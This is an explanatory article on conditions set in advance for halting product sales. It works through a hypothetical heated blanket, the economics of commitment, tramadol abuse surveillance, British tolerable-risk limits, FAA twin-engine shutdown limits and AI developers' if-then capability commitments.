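# Conditions set in advance for halting sales of a product

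## What a halt condition is and why it is written in advance

A halt condition is a statement, made in advance, that sales of a product or access to a capability will stop if a specified event occurs. A company can adopt one for its own product, or a regulator can attach one to a permission to sell. Versions of the idea exist for medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors, seeds and weedkillers, and since 2023 several AI companies have published policies that borrow from it. A promise to "take safety seriously and act on any concerns" is not a halt condition, because it is too vague for anyone to say later when the company broke it.

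### The six parts

The indicator is the quantity or event that someone watches. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which something must happen. A complete halt condition also names the source of the data, the decision-maker, the action that follows, and the restart condition, meaning what the seller must show before halted sales may resume. Suppose a company is about to sell a battery-heated blanket. Its halt condition might read like this:

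| Part | The blanket |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Burns needing medical treatment, per 100,000 blankets in use |
| Threshold | Four per 100,000 in any twelve months |
| Source of the data | Hospital emergency departments, with an outside laboratory doing the count |
| Decision-maker | The head of product safety, who does not answer to the sales department |
| Action | Shipments to all shops and websites stop within five days |
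| Restart condition | A new design passes the laboratory's overheating test on 500 blankets |

A gap in any row causes a different problem. If the condition names no data source, the company and its critics will count different burns. If it has no restart condition, the company must choose between a permanent ban and an improvised return. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) found much the same gaps in how American land agencies commit in advance to act if monitoring turns up a specified result, such as a decline in wildlife. People fought over who sets the threshold, who does the monitoring and what the trigger sets off. Schultz and Nie thought the hardest question was where to put the threshold.

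### Launch gates, recalls and commercial withdrawals

A launch gate is a condition that a product must meet before it first goes on sale. For instance, the blanket might have to pass a flammability test. That test uses sample blankets before any customer owns one, whereas a halt condition is based on what happens once customers are sleeping under their blankets.

A recall concerns the blankets already in people's homes. A company can halt sales without recalling those blankets, or it can recall one bad batch and keep selling the rest. A commercial withdrawal requires no evidence of harm, and a company that drops a blanket because nobody buys it can bring it back next winter without having to prove anything.

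### Automatic triggers, review triggers and expiry

An automatic trigger stops sales when the threshold is crossed, without a further decision. Once the head of product safety confirms the count, shipments end, regardless of her opinion of the blanket. A review trigger requires someone to investigate and decide whether to stop sales. A seller can use both, with a review at two burns per 100,000 and an automatic halt at four.

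Schultz and Nie describe a similar scheme in traffic-light terms. A red light corresponds to a legal standard that an agency may not cross. A yellow light calls for more protection, a different approach or slower extraction, and a green light means that conditions are good enough for more development. Their paper *Decision making triggers in adaptive management* examines three plans, covering salmon in the Columbia River, oil and gas development, and a protected habitat. In practice, outsiders had only limited means of enforcing the promised actions under any of these plans. How much they could enforce depended partly on which laws applied and how specifically the agencies had written the triggers.

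Automatic and review triggers risk different kinds of error. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called a red line, a fixed threshold that sets off a large response, "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Nobody can prevent an automatic halt by arguing against it, but sales will also halt on a false alarm, when chance or bad data push the count over the line and the product is no more harmful than people had accepted. A review guards against false alarms, but it reopens the question of whether to halt sales just when the seller has most to lose from the answer.

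Expiry by default needs no threshold. Permission to sell lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, so inaction ends sales instead of letting them continue. This suits products whose harms take years to measure. However, a good product can also go off sale because an office was slow to process the renewal.

### The case for deciding early

Before launch, the blanket company gives up little by promising to halt sales. Two years later it has a factory, a workforce, contracts with shops and customers who like the product. Halting sales is now far more expensive, even though four burns per 100,000 are just as bad as they were before launch.

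*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave this problem its standard form in economics. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there. But people can see that protecting the houses will be sensible once they are built, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees. Discretion, in Kydland and Prescott's sense, means choosing whatever is best in the current situation. Even a well-meaning and fully informed government with discretion would end up paying, because by the time it chooses, its earlier threat can no longer influence anyone. This was their reason for denying policymakers discretion, "not that they are stupid or evil". Discretion does as well as the best advance plan only if people's earlier decisions do not depend on what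 they expect the government to do later, or if those decisions do not affect the outcome.

*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) describes the result as a credibility problem, in which people disbelieve even a sincere announcement if they can see that the government will later be better off breaking it. The argument also applies to companies, since Kydland had already found the same paradox in a market with one dominant firm.

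The blanket shows how this can hurt the seller itself. Suppose a chain of shops is deciding whether to stock it, and everyone puts the chance that it proves dangerous at one in five. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are invented:

| What happens | Maker | Shops |
|---|---|---|
| The blanket is safe and sells | +10 | +5 |
| It is dangerous and the maker halts | −2 | 0 |
| It is dangerous and the maker keeps selling | +4 | −30 |
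| The shops never stock it | 0 | 0 |

If the shops trust the maker to halt, stocking the blanket is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 to them, and they order it. If they expect the maker to keep selling, it is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, and they refuse. Once the blankets are in the shops and customers report burns, halting costs the maker 2 and carrying on earns it 4, so a maker that is free to choose carries on. The shops can work this out beforehand, so they refuse to order and the maker earns nothing. A maker that had truly bound itself to halt could have expected 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6.

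This depends on the shops looking ahead and bearing the loss. If the harm falls on people with no say in the launch, such as the neighbours of someone whose flat catches fire, nobody withholds an order and the maker has no commercial reason to commit to a halt condition. A regulator would then have to impose one, preferably early, because regulators also find it harder to stop a product once many people use it and many jobs depend on it.

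Kydland and Prescott also advised that such rules be simple enough that a departure is obvious to everyone, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. The need for departures to be obvious is a reason to base the blanket's halt condition on a count of burns rather than a phrase like "unacceptable risk".

In experiments reported in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), senior executives given a failing new product showed a strong bias towards continuing with it. Giving them better information did little to reduce the bias, and neither did having them write their own stopping rule at launch. The two most effective measures were committing them to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new decision-maker for the decision to stop or continue. The new decision-maker worked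 slightly better, but neither measure removed the bias altogether. The products were failing commercially and not injuring anyone, so applying the result to safety is an inference. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a halt condition will be followed if a company writes its own and leaves it with the managers who launched the product.

### The case against deciding early

Kydland and Prescott showed that discretion can do worse than a fixed rule even when the policymaker knows the size and timing of every effect. A seller writing a halt condition before launch doesn't have that knowledge. The blanket company chose to count burns, but the real danger may turn out to be fumes from the battery, and people could fall ill while the burn count stays at one. This would be a missed harm, meaning a real excess of harm that never crosses the threshold. Or the burns may all come from one supplier's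 charger, and the condition would take every blanket off the market when replacing the charger would have been enough. Halting sales can also hurt people if customers go back to older and more dangerous heaters.

Where understanding is poor, Kydland and Prescott recommended passive policies, such as letting the money supply grow at a constant rate. It is hard to see an equivalent for a new product, since selling it and halting its sales both have consequences.

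Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop commitments of this kind for AI, has since criticized rigid ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword", because it makes the wrong action harder later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but makes the right action harder if they did not. He also describes how a drastic penalty can affect measurement. He works at Anthropic, an AI company that revised its policy in February 2026 after finding pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" there to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would have required a pause, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. A halt condition that depends on an honest count also gives people a reason to bias that count.

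Simplicity also has a drawback. Another of the researchers interviewed about red lines said that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the risk that prompted it. Burns are easy to count, but the count is only a rough measure of how dangerous the blanket is.

These are good objections to an automatic trigger that leads to severe action and cannot be amended. They are weaker against a trigger that starts a review, or against a condition that can be changed openly and after a delay. Waiting for better knowledge does not avoid the original problem, because by the time the seller knows more, it is also earning revenue from the product.

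### If-then commitments in AI

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the idea for AI. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, asked developers to state which observations would indicate that it was unsafe to keep building or releasing more capable models. It listed five components. The "limits" cover the indicator and the threshold, the "evaluation" supplies the data, and the "response" includes a pause that lasts until protections improve, which amounts to a restart condition. The other two are the protections themselves and accountability for carrying out the policy. Soon afterwards, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on companies to publish "if-then" commitments. It urged governments to go further and set requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches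 certain milestones and relax if progress slows.

Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on its proposal, set out the general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. If a model "has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them. X is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", meaning a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards.

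Karnofsky gives an example involving weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses the threshold if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer of such a model may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

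The blanket company acts after people have been burned. Karnofsky's commitment takes effect earlier, on evidence that a model could be used to cause serious harm, because a single successful use might be a catastrophe. It also usually requires the developer to add safeguards rather than halt, and the developer stops only if the safeguards are not ready. For an unreleased model, the commitment is therefore a condition for launch. It becomes a halt condition when a model already on sale is found to have crossed the threshold.

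The purpose was to prepare for severe risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Only models with the dangerous ability would need expensive safeguards. Karnofsky hoped this would appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is. Those who think it is close can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off can expect to pay for little beyond testing. METR had made the same case a year earlier. In his 2026 essay, Karnofsky adds that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted companies to work more urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build some agreement about the risks.

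In a follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) also responds to the complaint about poor knowledge. He argues that companies should not wait for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before committing to safeguards, since they do not wait for one before building more powerful systems. But he kept the list of thresholds short. He looked for threats that had a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion, and that required safeguards that would be hard to put in place. AI-assisted fraud, for example, might not qualify because banks could strengthen their defences after the first incidents.

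The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that if-then commitments remain a key part of frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies describe how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what they do about the results. Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough and thought that regulation would have to follow. He also didn't think the format suited every risk. He wrote that harms that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and may be best handled by watching for them and reacting.

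## Choosing what to measure

The company with the battery-heated blanket chose to count burns that needed medical treatment. It could instead have measured how hot the blanket gets in a laboratory, how often the safety switch cuts the power, or how many customers complain. Each measure would stop sales at a different time and give the seller different ways to keep the number low. American regulators faced a similar choice in 1995, when they let the painkiller tramadol onto the market on condition that a committee watched for abuse.

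### Four kinds of indicator

| Kind of indicator | The blanket | How early it warns | How closely it tracks the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product can do in tests | Surface temperature after eight hours folded double | Before anyone buys one | Loosely, because customers may treat it better or worse than the tester did |
| Near misses | The safety switch cuts the power, or a sheet scorches and nobody is hurt | Within weeks of launch | Fairly well, if a steady share of near misses turn into burns |
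| Reported incidents | Burns that customers or doctors write in about | After the first injuries | Each report may describe a real burn, but the total depends on who bothers to write |
| Harm in the population | Burns treated in a representative sample of hospitals | Last, sometimes years later | Most closely, though other causes get mixed in |

Only a test can reveal a danger before anyone buys the product, which is why Karnofsky's tripwires for AI depend on tests. But the tester chooses the conditions, which can affect the result. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2013), a proposal to control tramadol, describes clinical studies in which a single dose larger than doctors prescribe had rewarding effects close to those of morphine. A seller that tested only normal doses could have reported a reassuring result without falsifying anything. Tests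 can also continue after launch, as when laboratories check whether insects have become resistant to an insect-killing crop.

Near misses are more common than injuries, so a trend shows up sooner. But the count is easy to manipulate. The blanket company could halve it by making the safety switch less sensitive, which would make the blanket more dangerous. A rise in the count can also mislead if staff have only become better at recording near misses.

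Incident reports are often the first sign of a danger nobody thought to test for, such as fumes from a battery. But a company can keep the number of reports down by hiding the complaints form or by recording burns as "customer misuse".

Measuring harm in the population captures what people actually care about, and a seller has little influence over the figures if they come from hospitals or government surveys. But the figures arrive late, and the cause of the harm can be hard to work out. Many people who die with tramadol in their blood, for example, have also taken other drugs. Surveys may also change. The American survey of drug-related emergency visits was redesigned in 2003, so its earlier and later figures are not properly comparable.

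A halt condition can combine these measures. The blanket company might require the product to pass a temperature test before launch, review it in response to near misses and complaints, and reserve the automatic halt for burns in the hospital sample.

### Denominators and under-reporting

In a March letter to doctors, Ortho-McNeil (1996), which sold tramadol in the United States as Ultram, said it had received 115 reports of abuse, dependence, withdrawal or intentional overdose. It estimated that five million patients had used the drug, which gives a rate of 2.3 reports per 100,000 patients. If only 5,000 patients had used it, the same 115 reports would have meant a rate a thousand times higher.

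Comparing products by total misuse can also mislead when one has many more users. *Citizen Petition* (2019), in which the consumer group Public Citizen asked for stricter controls on tramadol, gives survey estimates that 1,455,000 Americans misused tramadol in 2018 and 486,000 misused morphine. The rates of misuse among people who took each drug were similar, at about 8.1 percent for tramadol and 7.9 percent for morphine.

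A rate can also hide growth in total harm. According to the DEA, emergency visits after non-medical use of tramadol rose 2.4-fold, from an estimated 4,849 in 2004 to 11,850 in 2008. Visits per 100,000 prescriptions ran between 28.4 and 33.9 from 2004 to 2007 and reached 45.8 in 2008, a rise of between 35 and 61 percent. The rest of the increase came from doctors writing more prescriptions. If a halt condition uses only the rate, total harm can keep growing with sales without triggering it, but if it uses only the count, almost any product will trigger it once it is popular enough. A seller could set a threshold for each.

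The denominator should also match how people are exposed. Sales figures are easy to get, but many of the blankets sold will be in a cupboard, so dividing burns by sales makes the burn rate look lower than it is for people who sleep under one.

Some collections of reports have no denominator. In *Tramadol IV*, a 2022 presentation to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Wiltrout pointed out that nobody can use the international database of side-effect reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

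Voluntary reports also miss most cases of harm. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with the product, know where to report it and make the effort to do so. If each of those four steps happened half the time, one case in sixteen would reach the database. Patients who abuse a drug may also hide the abuse.

*What is the addiction risk associated with tramadol?* (*The Journal of Family Practice*, 2005) cites 766 reports of tramadol abuse made to the FDA's voluntary system from 1995 to September 2004. Hospitals in the emergency-visit survey recorded more than 12,000 drug-related visits mentioning tramadol between 1995 and 2002 alone. A visit that mentions a drug is not necessarily a case of abuse, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but the voluntary system plainly caught only a small part of the problem.

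Woody, Senay and colleagues (2003), in *An independent assessment of MEDWatch reporting for abuse/dependence and withdrawal from Ultram*, found additional cases of abuse, though not of withdrawal, by asking 255 addiction specialists and researchers for reports. But asking people about a drug could prompt them to experiment with it, and Arfken and Cicero (2003), in *Postmarketing surveillance for drug abuse*, wanted better methods that would avoid this.

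### The committee that watched tramadol

Tramadol is a weak opioid, which acts on the same receptors as morphine. German doctors had prescribed it without special controls since 1977. American law sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules, each with different restrictions, and the FDA had to decide whether tramadol belonged in one. According to *A Comparison of the Abuse Liability of Tramadol, NSAIDs, and Hydrocodone* (Adams, Breiner and colleagues, 2006), the FDA's advisers recommended against scheduling tramadol in 1994 because earlier studies suggested little abuse, and because doctors are reluctant to prescribe controlled painkillers, which leaves patients in pain.

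*Physical dependence on Ultram® (tramadol hydrochloride)* (Senay, Adams and colleagues, 2003) describes the condition the advisers attached. An independent steering committee would look for unexpected abuse, and if it found high rates, it could immediately recommend that the FDA have the drug controlled. The FDA approved tramadol on these terms in March 1995. The condition was a review trigger, since the committee could only recommend action. Controlling the drug was also milder than halting sales, because doctors can still prescribe a controlled painkiller.

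Theodore Cicero, the Washington University researcher who led the committee, described its methods a year later in the Oncology NEWS International article *Postmarketing Surveillance for Drug Abuse Supports Nonscheduled Status of Tramadol*. The committee recruited 150 "key informants", such as directors of methadone clinics, who knew what people were taking on the street. Federally funded drug researchers also reported to the committee, which surveyed pain specialists and followed about 35 internet discussion groups for recreational drug users. It tracked sales by postal district because it expected abuse to appear in small pockets of the country.

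One such pocket was Atlanta, with 13 of the first 75 cases. Committee members went there and found that 12 of the 13 patients had a known history of opiate abuse. Well-meaning doctors had given them tramadol as a "nonaddictive" alternative. The committee told the company's sales staff to stress that the drug had low abuse potential rather than no abuse potential, and reports from Atlanta soon dropped sharply. Cicero took the drop as a sign that the visit had worked. But the cluster may have faded anyway, since clusters often arise partly by chance.

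Each month, the committee monitoring tramadol abuse divided the number of reported cases by the estimated number of patients prescribed the drug. *A postmarketing surveillance program to monitor Ultram (tramadol hydrochloride) abuse* (Cicero, Adams and colleagues, 1999) reports that this rate peaked at about two cases per 100,000 patients during the first 18 months and was below one per 100,000 in the 18 months before June 1998. In 97 percent of cases, the person had a history of substance abuse.

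Ortho-McNeil paid for this work. Inciardi, Cicero and colleagues disclosed in *The diversion of ultram®, ultracet®, and generic tramadol HCL* (2006) that all seven authors were paid consultants to the company. That doesn't show that anyone distorted the counts, and Woody and colleagues found that the committee and the company's own safety staff mostly arrived at similar rates. But both groups used cases that somebody had chosen to report, so their agreement is weak evidence about unreported cases.

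### A threshold in words only

Committee members described the trigger as "high rates" of abuse or "unexpectedly high" abuse. Neither their summaries of the programme nor the full report of their largest study includes a numerical threshold, though the committee may have set one without reporting it there.

The closest thing to a benchmark was the European rate of about 1.5 cases per 100,000 patients, which Oncology NEWS International reported as the reason for expecting little abuse. The American rate peaked higher, at about two. If the condition had been "above the European rate", the committee would have had to act within 18 months of launch, possibly on a false alarm. Because the condition included no number, the committee could treat the same peak as a passing period of experimentation. It may well have been right, but nobody could have shown that this reading broke the condition.

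The FDA's advisers met in April 1998 to consider whether to make tramadol a controlled substance after all, and to judge how well the committee was working. The drug stayed uncontrolled, but the advisers recommended that the committee start tracking diversion, the movement of the drug from legal suppliers to illegal users. The nationwide diversion survey was fully running by January 2002, almost seven years after the drug's launch.

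### Comparison drugs in place of a standard

The committee also commissioned a study of ordinary patients. No accepted scale existed for measuring abuse among people with chronic pain, and earlier estimates of opioid abuse ranged from zero to more than 30 percent. Adams and colleagues therefore compared tramadol with two other kinds of painkiller. Anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen, served as the low comparison because almost nobody abuses them. Hydrocodone, an opioid that people were known to abuse, served as the high comparison.

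The study enrolled 11,352 patients. Doctors were unwilling to let chance decide between an anti-inflammatory and hydrocodone for the same patient, so there were three arms:

- 1,475 patients received tramadol without randomization, for instance because anti-inflammatories were unsafe for them.
- 5,556 received either an anti-inflammatory or tramadol at random.
- 4,321 received either hydrocodone or tramadol at random.

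In the randomized arms, the doctor opened the next envelope in a box and filled in the prescription inside. One envelope in four held a prescription for tramadol. Doctors could change the drug afterward whenever they saw fit. Interviewers called each patient up to nine times over a year.

The committee scored the answers with what it called an Abuse Index. A patient got one point for raising the dose without the doctor's approval while never skipping or forgetting a dose, one for using the drug for purposes such as relieving distress or feeling intoxicated, and one for being unable to stop for reasons other than pain. Patients who had stopped taking the drug could get a fourth point for withdrawal symptoms. A patient counted as a case with two points out of three, or three out of four.

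| Patients counted as cases | Anti-inflammatories | Tramadol | Hydrocodone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one interview or more | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| At two interviews or more | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| At one or more, without counting good mood or intoxication alone as misuse | 1.06% | 1.07% | 2.24% |

The index picked out 2.7 percent of tramadol patients, but it also picked out 2.5 percent of people on drugs with almost no appeal to abusers, so most of the tramadol figure is probably background noise. Without that comparison, 2.7 percent would look alarming beside a surveillance rate of less than one in 100,000. The percentages also changed a great deal with the definition (almost 30 percent of hydrocodone patients showed at least one of the behaviours in the index), while the ranking of the drugs stayed the same. Without comparison drugs, the result would have depended largely on the definition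 chosen.

The study left out anyone whose doctor recognized a current drug problem, and no clinician checked whether the people counted as cases were abusing their medicine. The researchers analysed patients by the drug they were taking at each interview, and only about a third of those assigned to tramadol stayed on it, so the groups were no longer properly random. The study was also too small to show whether tramadol caused a small amount of abuse. By a rough calculation, its figures are compatible with up to about 700 more cases per 100,000 patients on tramadol than on anti-inflammatories.

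### Why tramadol became a controlled drug

A decade after tramadol's launch, Cicero, Inciardi and colleagues (2005) concluded from a quarterly survey of 309 drug-abuse experts and 100 police agencies that abuse of the drug remained very low, even after cheap generic versions arrived in 2002. In autumn 2005, the DEA received four petitions asking it to control tramadol. One came from a doctor whose research, according to Public Citizen, had ranked tramadol third among the drugs abused by physicians in Alabama and Michigan.

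DEA and the health department spent years reviewing the evidence. DEA relied on several sources outside the committee's network:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits after non-medical use | 4,849 (2004) | 16,251 (2010) |
| Exposures reported to poison centres | 3,769 (2004) | 12,424 (2011) |
| People who had ever used it non-medically | 994,000 (2002) | 2,614,000 (2011) |
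| Deaths involving tramadol in Florida | 106 (2003) | 379 (2011) |

These counts rose while prescriptions were also rising, and the number of people who have ever done something is bound to grow over time. Comparing rates gave a stronger argument. In 2008, tramadol had 45.8 emergency visits per 100,000 prescriptions, compared with 40.2 for codeine and 62.7 for propoxyphene, an opioid already in Schedule IV. Rates for hydrocodone and oxycodone were much higher. DEA's final rule, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014), put tramadol in Schedule IV from 18 August 2014, largely because its effects and pattern of abuse resembled propoxyphene's.

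Schedule IV is for drugs with a low potential for abuse compared with those in Schedule III, so the committee could have been right that abuse of tramadol was low, and DEA could still have been right to control it. The committee was checking whether abuse exceeded what people had expected in 1994, while DEA was asking which controlled drugs tramadol most resembled. The choice of comparison drug also mattered, since tramadol looked mild compared with hydrocodone but not compared with propoxyphene.

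Still, the surveillance missed a good deal. *What is the addiction risk associated with tramadol?* criticizes the monthly rate because it rested on voluntary reports and on a survey that only 49 percent of recipients returned. The informants also worked mainly with people who could get stronger opioids and had little reason to use tramadol. Addiction specialists mostly see people with a history of addiction, which may partly explain why 97 percent of the network's cases had one. In 2001 the manufacturer added a label warning that dependence was not limited to such patients.

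The committee's own programme included a study that used urine tests instead of relying on reports of abuse. It covered 1,601 health professionals whom state programmes were already monitoring for drug or alcohol problems. Of these, 140 tested positive for tramadol, and the researchers classed 39 as abusing it or experimenting extensively, a rate of 18 cases per 1,000 people per year. These were high-risk people with easy access to drugs, so the rate is a poor guide to abuse among ordinary patients, but it shows how much abuse direct measurement can find.

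Tramadol's legal status probably lowered the count of seized samples that police laboratories identified as tramadol, which was 82 in 2000 and 1,806 in 2012. The DEA thought the true numbers were substantially higher, because many laboratories may not have reported a drug that most states did not control.

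## Setting the threshold

The blanket company's limit of four burns per 100,000 blankets is invented. A real company could base its limit on a published standard for tolerable risk, on the record of similar products, or on how the cost of a halt compares with the harm it would prevent. It also has to allow for chance, because even a safe product will sometimes have an unusually high number of injuries in a year.

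### An absolute limit on risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, publishes limits on the chance that an activity kills a given person in a year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands:

| Band | Annual risk of death | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" | Too high for any but fairly exceptional groups |
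| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Extremely small beside the other risks of daily life |

HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. This limit goes back to a study of industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that after some improvements it was just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, and HSE applies it only to major industrial sites.

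HSE concedes that its upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". It derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. Public concern also tends to force action long before a risk nears the limit. Gas killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people a year in the late 1990s, which is inside the broadly acceptable band, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering tenants by skipping safety checks.

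The upper limit would be little help to the blanket company. If a million people slept under its blankets, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 deaths a year. The lower limit would mean one death a year, which a company could at least defend in public. But both limits cover only deaths, and the company is counting burns.

HSE calls these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense and states that the framework is not guidance for companies. In a nuclear risk document held by ONR, the nuclear regulator, HSE wrote that other industries need not have precisely the same limits. HSE (2025) said it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

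People in Britain disagree about who should choose such a number. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent report to the government, found that regulators often made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. It recommended that the government, rather than regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. In its response to Parliament, the government promised an expert panel on how the nuclear industry and its regulators interpret HSE's framework. The panel was due to report by June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

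### A comparison with existing products

The blanket company could instead promise to halt sales if its blankets burn people more often than ordinary electric blankets do. Nobody then has to say how many burns are tolerable, since people have already accepted ordinary electric blankets.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compares some new twin-engine aircraft that airlines want to fly far from any airport with aircraft already approved for such routes. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, failures in a new model's flight tests must be consistent in type and frequency with what the agency would expect of the approved aircraft.

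A comparison can also cancel out some errors in the data. If only one burn in sixteen reaches the database, the company's count and the count for ordinary blankets are both far too low, but the ratio between them may still be right. The ratio will be wrong if people are more likely to report a burn from an unfamiliar product, which is quite plausible.

The choice of comparison product can decide the result, as it did for tramadol. A company left to choose would be tempted to pick the most dangerous blanket on the market. The most useful comparison is usually with whatever customers would use if the product were no longer sold. Suppose the new blanket has 100,000 users and reaches its threshold when four of them are burned in a year. If sales stopped and half of those users went back to old heaters, which burn ten people per 100,000 each year, five would be burned, so the halt would cause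 one extra burn a year.

### Weighing the costs

Neither a fixed limit nor a comparison takes account of how expensive a halt would be, or how sure anyone is that the harm is real. A simple calculation can include both. Let C be the cost of halting, L the loss that a halt would prevent if the harm is real, and p the probability that it is real. With C at 5 million dollars and L at 50 million, the costs in millions are:

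| | The harm is real | The harm is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 5 | 5 |
| Keep selling | 50 | 0 |

Halting costs C in either case. The expected cost of continuing is p × L, plus (1 − p) × 0. Halting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or when

p > C/L = 5/50 = 0.1.

The company should halt sales once it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the blanket is dangerous. Waiting until danger is more likely than not would be far too late, since at 40 percent the expected cost of continuing is already 20 million. Meteorologists use the same rule to decide when a forecast of frost justifies the expense of protecting an orchard.

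The threshold depends heavily on what C and L include. C should include losses to customers, such as burns from the heaters they go back to using. L should include only the harm that a halt can still prevent. If the company has already sold most of the blankets it will ever sell, stopping shipments might prevent only 8 million in harm, and the threshold rises to 63 percent. Estimating L does not settle whether to halt, as the FAA found when it had a forecast of further Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

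The condition should also specify that L covers everyone's losses, not just the company's. Suppose the law would make the company pay only 6 million of the 50 million in compensation. If it counted only that 6 million, the company would keep selling under the rule until it was 83 percent sure that the blanket was dangerous. A seller can therefore follow the rule honestly and still halt much too late for its customers.

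HSE's advice on housing near chemical plants shows the effect of a low C. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making existing sites safer. HSE therefore advises against most significant housing developments where the annual risk of death is above 10 in a million, while its limit for the public is 100 in a million. It calculates the two risks somewhat differently, but it applies the stricter figure where refusal costs least, and the same reasoning supports strict launch gates.

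When the possible loss is enormous, a small probability of it is enough to justify halting sales. Karnofsky's list of AI threats started at $10 billion in damage. If pausing sales of a model cost $100 million and would prevent a loss of that size, the threshold would be a 1 percent chance of the loss.

A review costs less than a halt, so a weaker signal can justify a review. Suppose an investigation costs half a million dollars, reliably shows whether the blanket is dangerous, and is quick enough that few people are hurt in the meantime. If the danger is real, the company then halts sales and saves L − C, or $45 million. The investigation is worthwhile when p is above 0.5/45, or about 1 percent. This is a good reason to set the review trigger well below the automatic one.

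The rule's weakness is that people who disagree about the blanket will also disagree about p, the probability that it is dangerous, and the seller will tend to favour a low number. A halt condition can reduce the argument by fixing in advance how many burns will be enough to stop sales. Choosing that number requires some statistics, and aircraft engines are a convenient example.

### Engine shutdowns far from an airport

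A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but that engine could also fail before the aircraft lands, so regulators limit how far from an airport it may fly. According to FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a 1953 rule kept twin-engine and three-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport. As engines improved, the agency extended the limit for approved twins to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

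FAA regulations now set a maximum rate of engine shutdowns in flight for each distance:

| Approved distance from an airport, in flying time on one engine | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once all operators have made the required corrections |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 |

The 0.02 limit also applies to a special approval for 207 minutes in the North Pacific. The shutdown rate is an average over the past 12 months for every aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. It includes shutdowns from all causes except those planned for training.

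A limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours allows one shutdown in every 50,000 engine-hours. In the simplest calculation, the chance that the remaining engine stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.02/1,000, or about 1 in 17,000. With a limit of 0.05 and a two-hour diversion, it is 1 in 10,000. Longer diversions give the second engine more time to fail, so the limit must be lower to keep the risk the same. The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. Making the same maintenance mistake on both engines would violate that assumption, which is one reason the FAA limits servicing both at once.

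FAA (2007) explained that the 0.02 figure came from a relative-risk model, under which a 180-minute diversion would be safe at that rate. The same limit also applies before launch. To qualify through its service record, a new combination normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of experience and a rate within the limit, though the FAA can approve exceptions to both.

Exceeding the limit does not stop flights. Manufacturers must report the fleet's rate every month, or every quarter if it has stayed low enough for long enough. They must investigate any shutdown that results from the design of their product and send airlines appropriate service information, such as instructions to inspect or replace a part, to keep the average within the limit.

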